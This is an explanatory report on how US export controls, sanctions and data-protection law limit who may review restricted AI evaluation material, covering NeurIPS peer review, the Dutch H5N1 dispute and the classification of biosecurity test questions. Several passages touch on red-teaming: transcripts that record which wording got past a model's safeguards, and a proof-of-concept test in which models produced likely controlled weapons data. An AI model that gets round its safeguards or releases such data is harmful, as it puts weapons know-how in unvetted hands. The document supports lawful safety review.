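# Legal limits on sharing restricted AI evaluation material across borders, and who can review it

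## Restricted submissions, their reviewers and the laws that apply

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and often want outside experts to check the results. Some test material is sensitive enough that the law limits who may see it. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco wants a British biosecurity expert who works in the same office to review its model's answers to a biological test. US export law may treat showing the expert those answers as an export to Britain, even though they never leave the building.

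According to three lawyers, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, government permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish testing in weeks. So a laboratory can delay its release, restrict the work to US citizens and lose some of the best reviewers, or go ahead without permission and risk civil and criminal penalties. It is less clear how often this happens. The article names no laboratory that a regulator has penalised for showing test results to a colleague. Its best evidence from industry is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

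Not every export needs permission, either. The US Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data about them. The EAR require no licence for much biological information when the recipient's country is an ally such as Britain, but the ITAR make no similar allowance for military agents.

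### The submissions and who reviews them

Here, a submission means any package sent to outside reviewers, and evaluation material means the test questions, transcripts, results, data and model access that the submission is based on. The most familiar submission is a research paper. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, a paper passes through reviewers and several ranks of chairs, and NeurIPS requires all of them to keep everything about the review confidential. Most are volunteers, and they work in many countries. Authors do not normally learn who the reviewers are, so they cannot check a reviewer's nationality or employer before that person receives the paper.

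A developer knows who reviews its safety report, because it argues in writing that a model's risks are low and then asks an outside evaluator to test the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this work for Anthropic more than once. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). One of the documents was a draft critique of the safety report, written by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, was also based on an unredacted copy, and it covers both the argument and the redactions in the public version. A submission's restricted annex is the part that the developer withholds from the public and shows only to approved reviewers.

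Such reviews have since expanded to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues also name commercial evaluators, including Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and note that this small field often relies on foreign nationals.

A developer can also hand over the model itself, usually to a government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity,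 biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A government tester such as CAISI, which works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, can draw on expertise that private reviewers lack. But it also answers to a government, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

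### What the package contains

Test questions can be sensitive before any model has answered them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe biological tests in which evaluators ask a model to design pathogen sequences and draft the matching laboratory protocols. A question precise enough to draw out a production method for the toxin ricin may contain part of that method. Developers also have a non-legal reason for secrecy, because a published question may end up in the training data of later models and no longer be a valid test of their abilities.

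Transcripts, the full record of what testers typed and what the model replied, usually reveal more, including which wording got past the model's safeguards. Even a model trained only on public text may combine it into something no public source contains, so a laboratory cannot assume its transcripts count as public information.

Whether the EAR cover evaluation results depends on what the results contain. The regulations apply to "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A bare score, such as 70 correct answers out of 100, seems to fall outside that definition because nobody can make anything with it, but a report that quotes the model's best answers may well be covered.

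Tests of hacking ability reveal real software flaws. *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, cites reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Until someone fixes such a flaw, each extra reader is another person who could exploit or leak it. The article also cites a press report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and a description of those vulnerabilities might itself be secret.

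Some evaluations use real conversations to show how people misuse a model or how it behaves outside the laboratory. Users tell chatbots about their health, families and employers, and deleting names does not always hide users' identities. Data-protection law restricts who may receive such records and where.

Last, a reviewer may need access to the model. If the reviewer uses an interface, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and can log, limit or cut off what the reviewer does. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it independently, and the developer can't be sure of getting every copy back. In August 2026 the EAR still contained an entry for model weights, although the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that introduced it. Interface access is harder to classify under the EAR, because the reviewer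 receives the model's answers but not the model itself.

### What the legal terms mean

*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing someone the material counts as release if it reveals the technology, even if they don't receive a copy, and so does discussing the technology with them.

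The glossary of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. So if the British expert in San Francisco holds a green card, showing them the transcripts is not a deemed export.

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer, and a licence exception permits a whole class of transfers without an application. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that defence contractors, chip makers and research universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades, using written plans that govern which employees may see which information. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule doesn't apply to most university research, because the information is not controlled or an exclusion covers it. Unpublished weapons tests at a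 private company have a weaker claim to those exclusions.

In data-protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a data transfer means sending personal data to another country or making it accessible from there. A reviewer in Boston who opens a European user's conversation on a server in Dublin may cause a transfer even though the file stays there.

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, organisations or countries. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers US sanctions, which Berkeley Lab describes as covering "anything of value, either tangible or intangible". They can cover peer review, which NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* lists among the services that the conference may not provide to anyone on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals. NeurIPS also refuses submissions from people who represent or are affiliated with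 a listed party.

"Classification" has two meanings. Export lawyers classify an item by finding its entry on a control list. Governments classify information by marking it secret. Readers then need a security clearance (a government's finding that a person may see information up to a given level) and normally a need to see the information for their work. A document that has not been marked secret can still need an export licence.

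### What each law asks about a reviewer

A laboratory that sends controlled technology in an ordinary email to a US citizen working in London has exported it, because the technology has left the United States, even though the recipient is not a foreign person. Inside the country, the rules depend on the recipient's nationality, which the EAR and the ITAR count differently. Under the EAR, a release goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, it goes to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A reviewer who was born Iranian and is now only British therefore counts as British under the EAR and as both Iranian and British under the ITAR.

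Sanctions apply according to a person's affiliation. The NeurIPS policy excludes an American who represents a listed company but allows a foreign citizen at an unlisted university to take part. Under secrecy law, access depends on clearance, so a US citizen in Washington without clearance may not read a secret annex, however expert they are.

One provision of the EAR covers companies outside the United States that lawfully hold controlled technology and want to show it to an employee from a third country. BIS considers the employee's nationality, whether the job is permanent and regular, where the employee would see the technology and, as one way of qualifying, whether the host government has cleared the employee. A list of reviewers' nationalities would therefore not be enough to determine who may see the material.

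| Material | Law most likely to apply | What it asks about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and transcripts on biological or chemical weapons | EAR; ITAR for military agents | Location, nationality |
| Scores without technical detail | Often none | Usually nothing |
| Unrepaired software flaws | EAR; secrecy law if the system is classified | Location, nationality, clearance |
| User conversations | Data-protection law | Location, employer |
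| Access to an unreleased model | EAR, often through an order to one company | Location, nationality |
| Model weights | EAR | Location, nationality |
| Classified annex | Secrecy law | Clearance, need to see it |

Sanctions can apply to every row, since they depend on who receives the material and hardly at all on what it is.

### Exclusions that do not come from law

A legal bar binds the developer whether or not it agrees, and only the government can lift it. The bar may appear in published regulations or in a letter to a single company. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that a specified transfer now needs a licence. HSF Kramer calls these letters an informal tool, and they do arrive informally, but the licence requirement they impose is binding. The department's order of June 2026, which cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models for less than three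 weeks, was also a legal bar.

A contract can exclude the same people without government involvement. The supplier of a set of test questions may allow only named individuals to read them, or a software maker may share details of a flaw on condition that the recipient does not pass them on. The other party to the contract can permit wider access, but an export licence would not remove the contractual restriction.

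Developers can also restrict access by choice. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and let only the US government and a few dozen trusted companies test it. What developers leave out of a report can matter as much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted one incident in full from a public risk report, although its own model, Claude, had judged the incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account.

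Governments can also ask companies to delay sharing models with foreign testers. In September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). These accounts describe a request, which a company may lawfully refuse, though it may be reluctant to. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the US government's own pre-release review is, because Anthropic became subject to export controls days after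 it had cooperated with the government.

A company's decision to restrict its research can also bring that research under export law. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish fall outside the EAR. Once a company decides to keep those results restricted or proprietary, BIS treats any technology in them as subject to the regulations. Not every transfer then needs a licence, but the developer has to check. If a laboratory withholds its transcripts out of caution, it may therefore raise an export question that prevents its British colleague from reading them.

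People also mistake their own caution for law. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that on 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that, for the first time, explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. Confusion followed, including over who could edit and review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS then apologised because the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The organisers blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. Anyone told that "the law" excludes a reviewer should ask which rule, letter or contract clause does so, and who can waive it.

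## Sending a paper to journal or conference reviewers

A research paper is the easiest submission to send abroad. US export law allows authors to share unpublished work with peer reviewers, many of whom are in other countries, but only if the authors intend to publish it. AI safety papers, however, often depend on material that their authors never want to make public.

### Manuscripts that will become public

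The EAR do not apply to published information, meaning unclassified information that anyone can already get, so its owner does not need to apply for a licence or check anyone's nationality. Section 734.7, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, gives examples of how technology or software becomes "published", such as through subscriptions open to everybody, in a public library, at an open conference or on a public website.

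Paragraph (a)(5) treats submitting a manuscript for review as publication, even though the manuscript isn't public yet, provided the authors intend the information to become publicly available if the journal or conference accepts it. The same rule covers presentations, computer-readable datasets, formulas, images and algorithms. The recipients may be "domestic or foreign" co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals and similar publications, researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of open conferences.

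So the reviewer's nationality and the outcome of the review don't matter under this paragraph. If a journal rejects the paper, the authors have still sent it lawfully, because the test is whether they intended it to be made public if accepted. The paragraph fits a conference such as NeurIPS slightly less well, since it names journal reviewers and conference organisers but not conference reviewers. The sensible reading is that conference reviewers act for the organisers, and the section's list of examples is not complete anyway. A developer that sends a safety report to a hired evaluator has a harder case to make, because the evaluator works for neither a journal nor a conference.

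The test hardly depends on how dangerous the information is. Apart from exceptions for certain encryption software and for files ready to make firearm parts, it is the same for a paper on pathogen design as for one on image compression. When the Bureau of Industry and Security last rewrote the section, one commenter called publication by internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of intentional abuse. The agency answered in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published technology is not subject to the EAR. An author who sincerely plans to publish a hazardous protocol can therefore send it to a reviewer in any country without breaking the EAR, although other laws or the journal may still prohibit this.

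### When the authors hold something back

A second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research at a company laboratory can qualify, as can university research. BIS presumes that university research is fundamental, but the presumption fails if the work doesn't meet the definition.

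The second note to paragraph (a) is the one that affects AI evaluations, because it ends the exclusion for results that their owner decides to restrict. The note applies only to the part held back, so a team that withholds one dataset keeps the exclusion for the rest of its paper. It applies from the moment of the decision. If a team submits everything in good faith and a reviewer then persuades it that an appendix is too dangerous to print, the team did nothing wrong by submitting the appendix, but it needs to check the export rules before sending it to anyone else. A dated record of the decision to withhold the appendix would be useful.

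An agreement with a sponsor can also determine whether results count as intended for publication. A university team may let the developer that funds its work read the draft solely to check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the developer supplied. The results still count in that case, and also if the developer briefly delays the paper to protect a patent. But if the contract lets the developer suppress findings it dislikes, the results no longer qualify, because the researchers aren't free to publish them.

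Material the developer gives the team at the start needs its own check. If the team receives unpublished transcripts to analyse, its plan to publish an analysis doesn't make the transcripts fundamental research. BIS made this point in a 2016 note, explaining that information nobody intends to publish is not fundamental research.

Authors might withhold a set of questions until developers have strengthened their models' safeguards. The questions can qualify as the results of fundamental research only once every restriction has ended. Authors can also voluntarily submit a paper for US government review before publication and keep the exclusion, as long as they release the work in line with that review and any resulting controls.

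### The narrower test for military items

The ITAR have their own category of unrestricted information, the "public domain", which is harder to qualify for. In a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, checked in February 2026, the routes include bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents, and unlimited distribution at a conference in the United States. Information also qualifies if it is publicly released in any form after the responsible US government department approves it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) contains the same routes under an older section number. Neither version includes sending a manuscript to a reviewer as a route.

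This gap matters a lot for a paper containing technical data on a military agent, because the library and conference routes are available only after publication and a foreign reviewer needs the paper months earlier. The conference route also requires the event to take place in the United States. The main NeurIPS meeting in 2026 is in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

The ITAR recognise fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A professor at one may be able to rely on this provision, but an AI company's staff can't, even if they do the same experiment and plan to publish all of it. They would have to remove the controlled data, get the government's approval to release it, or get permission to share it with the reviewers.

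Eleven commenters on the 2016 EAR rule said there was a significant gap between the two departments' standards for review before publication, and wanted both to adopt the EAR version. The State Department put off its own revision, and its old list was still in force a decade later. Most AI papers contain nothing on the military list, so the mismatch won't affect them. But researchers have to check that a paper contains nothing on that list before they rely on the more generous EAR test.

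### A paper with 200 withheld questions

Suppose a US company tests a new model on 200 hazardous biology questions, and it answers 140 correctly. The company's researchers write a paper for NeurIPS that describes how they wrote the questions, who graded the answers and how the model compares with human experts. The paper also includes five harmless sample questions written for it. All of this will be public if NeurIPS accepts the paper. The 200 test questions will stay secret because some of them contain working details about dangerous pathogens.

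The authors intend to publish the paper's full text, so under paragraph (a)(5) it counts as published when they submit it. If it contains no ITAR technical data, it can go to a reviewer in London, Bangalore or Beijing, and the authors don't need to know where the reviewer is. Only sanctions still limit who may take part in the review.

The questions fail the same test, because the authors don't intend to ever publish them. They also can't rely on the fundamental-research exclusion, because they have decided to restrict the questions. Any technology in the questions is therefore subject to the EAR, and the authors have to work out which questions contain controlled technology and whether it requires a licence for a given reviewer's country. They may well not need a licence, since many biology questions contain nothing that would help anyone make a controlled item, and the rules for biological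 information are lenient towards allied countries.

Reviewers' duty of confidentiality lowers the risk of a leak, but it doesn't make the questions "published". At NeurIPS, that duty also covers supplementary code and data, which authors may upload in a file of up to 100 megabytes (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). Paragraph (a)(5) depends on the authors' intention to make the material public, and confidential review of permanently secret material is close to the opposite. An appendix marked "for reviewers only" fails for the same reason. Because NeurIPS chooses the reviewers, the company would also be sending controlled material to people whose countries it doesn't know.

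The practical course is to leave the 200 questions out of the upload. NeurIPS allows for this up to a point: its guidelines for new datasets call for the paper to describe any access restrictions, and authors who can't follow the guidelines should explain why. The authors could also publish part of the set. If they decide that 50 of the questions are safe to release, those 50 can travel with the manuscript and the other 150 wait for the export check. (Splitting the set this way works only if the authors really will publish the 50.)

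A reviewer who sees only the text can check the statistics and criticise the grading method, but can't tell whether the questions are any good. If the answers to 60 of the 200 questions appear on the first page of a web search, the score of 140 means much less than it seems to, and the reviewer has no way to notice. Letting reviewers who pass the export check securely view a restricted annex can partly solve this. Otherwise, the paper should state that nobody outside the company has examined the questions.

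### The Dutch flu paper

This is all US law, and other governments need not treat submission as publication. The best-known dispute began when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a meeting in Malta his team's work on the airborne spread of H5N1 bird flu. He wanted to publish the details in the American journal *Science*.

According to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the debate that followed in the United States surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, wrote to parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. The government would weigh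 health and safety risks before granting one.

At first, Fouchier said he would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript" because he didn't want to create a precedent, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He argued that the study was basic scientific research, which the export rules exempted, although he also thought it would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. A Dutch official replied that the government had concluded from a detailed analysis of the legislation that the exemption did not apply.

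Fouchier eventually applied for an export licence under protest. By refusing, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012, but it had established in practice that a scientist needed its permission to send a paper. It later acknowledged in a parliamentary paper that it had confronted Fouchier at a very late stage.

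Erasmus then challenged the requirement itself in court. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland sided with the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that judges should read exceptions to the export rules strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. If that were settled law, a researcher's sincere belief that the exemption applied would offer little protection.

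In the summer of 2015, the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. (UNODA dates the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Erasmus, Fouchier's employer, had already applied for and received the licence. By complying under protest, he and Erasmus had removed the dispute they wanted a court to resolve. The appeal court did not decide whether Fouchier was right about basic research, so that question remains unsettled.

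No Dutch appeal court decided whether sending a manuscript to a foreign journal is an export that needs a licence, whether the H5N1 study was basic research, or who gets to judge. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis calls the basic-research exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States.

The Dutch case matters for the paper with 200 questions if one of its authors works in Rotterdam. The EAR allows the American authors to send the text to any reviewer. The Dutch author can't assume the same, even for the part that everyone intends to publish, and should ask the national export authority before submission. Fouchier's experience suggests asking while the authors can still change the paper's contents.

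### Peer review as a "service"

The University of Maine's *Export Control Regulations (ECR) Exclusions* notes that the research exceptions in the EAR and the ITAR do not extend to the sanctions rules of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). A US journal may therefore be unable to deal with an author even if the paper is free of export control.

US law exempts information and informational materials from many sanctions, so a US publisher can generally import a finished foreign article. But a journal also finds reviewers, passes on their criticisms and edits the text. The difficulty is that this work improves the paper, so it looks rather like a "service" to the author.

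In 2003, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) ruled that US journals needed government permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries. It reversed the ruling in 2004. According to The Transmitter, journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US professional society, could then continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

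The 2004 decision had limits. According to an AI-generated timeline that Caixin Global attached to its reporting, ordinary peer review and copyediting are permissible, but substantially rewriting or restructuring a paper, or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party, could still be a prohibited service. On that account, a reviewer can list faults in an Iranian team's experiment, but redesigning the experiment and drafting the new methods section might be prohibited.

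The 2004 decision dealt with authors in embargoed countries, whereas most of the recent argument is about the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations whose assets the US government freezes and with whom Americans may do almost no business. Whether a journal may review an SDN's paper is a harder question, and no court has ruled on it directly, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis. The closest precedent it identifies is a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences, under conditions that ruled out payments and technical assistance. Giving a talk is also simpler than going through several rounds of comments and revisions, so the settlement doesn't obviously protect peer review.

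Most discussion concerns listed authors, because they receive the service. Listed reviewers pose a problem too, because the SDN rules bar Americans from nearly any transaction with a listed party, and accepting a reviewer's unpaid work might count as one. A US organisation that invites reviewers should therefore screen them as well as the authors.

### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

In 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. IEEE responded by restricting Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the China Computer Federation, an academic society, protested. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the Commerce Department then clarified that peer review was not a controlled service under the EAR, and this ended the dispute.

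The account is second-hand, but its legal point matches what BIS had written three years earlier. The EAR mostly control goods, software and technology, and do not control services as such. The narrow exceptions include certain work that Americans do in connection with missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

Another reason the listing should not have affected ordinary reviewers is that the Entity List restricts items subject to the EAR, and a manuscript that its authors intend to publish is not subject to the EAR. A Huawei engineer who reviewed one therefore received nothing that the listing controlled. If a journal had sent the same engineer a restricted annex with the 200 withheld biology questions, any technology in them would have been subject to the EAR, and a licence could have been required because the engineer worked for Huawei.

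### NeurIPS in March 2026

Seven years later, NeurIPS had a similar problem under a different law. The first wording of its handbook of 23 March 2026 ruled out services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so NeurIPS would neither accept nor publish their papers. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool for the names of those institutions.

NeurIPS's main mistake was linking to everything in the sanctions tool, which covers several lists with different legal effects. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* highlights the SDN list and a list of companies that the US government ties to China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. Americans may not trade the publicly listed securities of companies on the second list, but that rule doesn't apply to academic papers. NeurIPS nevertheless barred submissions from those companies by including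 that list.

Some news coverage also confused the lists. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the linked database also included the Commerce Department's Entity List, while the AI-generated notes beside Caixin Global's article placed Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list. The second error would matter to anyone deciding whether to invite a reviewer from Huawei, which is a good reason to check names against the official lists and record which list each name is on.

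On 25 March the CCF responded by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large government-affiliated body, then stopped funding travel to the conference. Reuters reported that CAST also decided to stop counting NeurIPS papers as research outputs for its funding programmes, although it would still recognise their academic impact if Chinese academic societies vouched for it.

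The conference depends heavily on these researchers. About half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, according to an analysis by *The Economist* cited in WIRED. The conference also needed more than 20,000 reviewers that year and 1,600 area chairs to oversee them. At least six scholars publicly declined to be area chairs in 2026 because of the policy, including Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020. US law did not exclude Jiang or Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore. The Transmitter reported that Tan refused to review although she was neither a citizen of a sanctioned country nor affiliated with a listed institution.

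NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a matter of "legal requirements" and said it was consulting lawyers. On 27 March it apologised for the link. In the statement, which is still on the conference's home page, the organisers say they never meant to go beyond their obligations (NeurIPS, 2026).

The current policy applies only to SDNs and to anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN", so Huawei's researchers can submit again. The new text was meant to correct a legal error, but it wrongly describes OFAC as part of the State Department. This mistake doesn't affect anyone's rights.

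| Who submits the paper | What US law required | Handbook of 23 March | Policy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An SDN | No services, though no court has decided whether peer review is one | No submissions | No submissions |
| Someone affiliated with an SDN | Unclear; depends on whether the SDN is in effect receiving the service | No submissions from anyone representing a sanctioned institution | No submissions if NeurIPS reasonably believes the affiliation exists |
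| A company only on the military-industrial list | A ban on trading its securities, with no rule on papers | No submissions | Submissions allowed |

NeurIPS may still be stricter than the law requires in the case shown in the middle row. A person who works for a listed organisation isn't automatically on the list, and "affiliated" could mean an employee, a visiting fellow or someone with a small grant. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* regards the first version's vague treatment of affiliation as a cautious choice by the foundation's lawyers that the law did not compel. The revised policy is clearer about which list matters, but it does not define affiliation either.

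In the weeks after the apology, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its position on NeurIPS papers. One former area chair said that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" in China and hurt their careers. The four days of confusion may have reduced the conference's pool of qualified reviewers more than the SDN rule does.

The correction is also less secure than the one in 2019, when the Commerce Department itself cleared up the IEEE question. In 2026 NeurIPS changed its own reading of the law, and OFAC issued no clarification. OFAC could settle the point with guidance or a licence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could at least have stated whether the organisers had asked for an exemption.

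## Sharing weapons and cyber test material under US export controls

The researchers who kept 200 biology questions out of their NeurIPS paper may still want outside experts to review the questions. They can often share them lawfully, but they must first work out which US rules cover the questions and check each expert against those rules. The same applies to a developer that shows a restricted annex to a hired evaluator, and to a laboratory with foreign persons on its testing team.

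The checks go in this order:

1. Decide whether the ITAR or the EAR cover the material.
2. Find its entry on the relevant control list.
3. Establish each reviewer's nationality, residency, employer and location.
4. Look for a rule or exception that makes a licence unnecessary.
5. Apply for a licence if nothing fits.

Checking which export controls apply to each question before checking the reviewers' nationalities saves time, because the same British expert may need no licence for one question and a State Department licence for the next.

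### Which rules cover a question or an answer

The ITAR come first because the EAR don't apply to anything the State Department controls exclusively. The ITAR cover "technical data", roughly the information someone needs to design, make, operate or repair an item on the US Munitions List. *22 CFR Part 120* excludes from this definition general scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The ITAR therefore don't cover a model's explanation of how viruses enter cells, but they probably cover instructions for producing a militarised agent.

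Biological agents are in Category XIV of that list. Southern Illinois University's *United States Munitions List (USML) Category XIV Chemicals and Biologicals Listing* includes agents with artificial genetic changes that are known or reasonably expected to increase certain properties, such as persistence in the field. This test is hard to apply to an AI evaluation because evaluators ask models to propose changes to pathogens. An answer may describe an organism that nobody has made, and someone has to judge what the change would do. Under the ITAR, the intended use of an item after export, even a peaceful one, is not by itself a factor in deciding whether the regulations cover it.

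A company that can't tell which regime applies may ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) gives a preliminary response within 10 working days, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. If the company has no final answer after 45 days, it may ask for faster handling.

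If the ITAR don't apply, the company turns to the Commerce Control List. *Controlled Items*, guidance from Oregon Health & Science University, puts many pathogens and toxins under entry 1C351, and genetic elements and genetically modified organisms under 1C353. The C stands for materials. Reviewers normally receive text rather than toxins, so the entries marked E, for technology, are the ones that matter to them. Bloomfield and colleagues say the information controlled by the EAR includes proprietary knowledge of how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin.

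Technology that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list is labelled EAR99. It usually needs no licence, although Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* says that the destination, recipient or intended use can still make one necessary.

BIS will classify material on request. It normally accepts no more than six items at a time, and applicants must recommend a classification and give reasons, according to BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. A company with 200 test questions will therefore do most of the sorting itself and ask BIS about the doubtful ones. Suppose it finds that 170 questions contain no listed technology, 25 contain technology on the Commerce list and 5 may contain ITAR technical data. It can send the 170 to most reviewers after a sanctions check. Whether it can send the 25 depends on each reviewer's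 country, and it needs the State Department's approval to show the 5 to almost any foreign person.

The model's 200 answers need sorting separately, since a harmless question can draw out a controlled answer.

### Controlled answers from public training data

Both sets of regulations define what they control by its content, regardless of how the information came to exist, so a missile schematic gets the same treatment whether an engineer or a model drew it. The law can therefore restrict a model's answer even if the model learned only from public text, and the exclusions for public information don't always exempt it.

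A model's answer may be new, and the ITAR's "public domain" category is narrower than the EAR's "published" category. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that giving an answer to one user isn't publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

An answer that only repeats a published protocol is still published information, but to rely on this the laboratory has to compare the answer with the literature. Just Security estimates that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes an expert hours. At two hours each, 200 answers would occupy one specialist for ten working weeks. Many would take minutes, but the difficult ones most need outside review.

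The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation that works on AI policy and export controls, tested whether current models produce such material. It asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of item on the Munitions List, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The institute assessed the answers with an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether the ITAR covered particular items. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

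This is decent evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. The institute called the test a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct. The Just Security article doesn't give the number of questions or the success rate, or explain how the assessors established that the answers weren't already public. The institute withheld the categories to avoid providing a roadmap, so outsiders can't repeat the test. "Likely qualify" is an expert's opinion, not a government ruling.

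The test probably understates the difficulty for evaluators in one respect. Evaluators deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards, so their transcripts are more likely to contain controlled information than the institute's were.

### Whose country counts

The reviewer's country is the next check. For a release inside the United States, the two regimes can give different answers about the same person:

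| Reviewer | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen with no other status | Britain | Britain |
| South African citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain | Britain | South Africa and Britain |
| Former South African citizen who is now only Canadian | Canada | South Africa and Canada |
| South African citizen with a US green card | None, because this is not a foreign person | None, for the same reason |

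Under the EAR, a reviewer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country a release counts as going to. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013 but still on its website, give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain. BIS treats a release to that person as a release to Britain, whether it happens in Britain, Germany or the United States. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS will look at family, profession, finances and employment to decide which country the person has stronger ties to.

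In 2022 the State Department proposed that the ITAR count only the citizenships and permanent residencies a person still holds. The law firm Wilson Sonsini welcomed the proposal because asking employees about former nationalities can conflict with anti-discrimination law in places such as Australia, Canada and the European Union. But as of September 2026 the ITAR still counts past citizenships, so the former South African in the table is still treated as South African under the rules.

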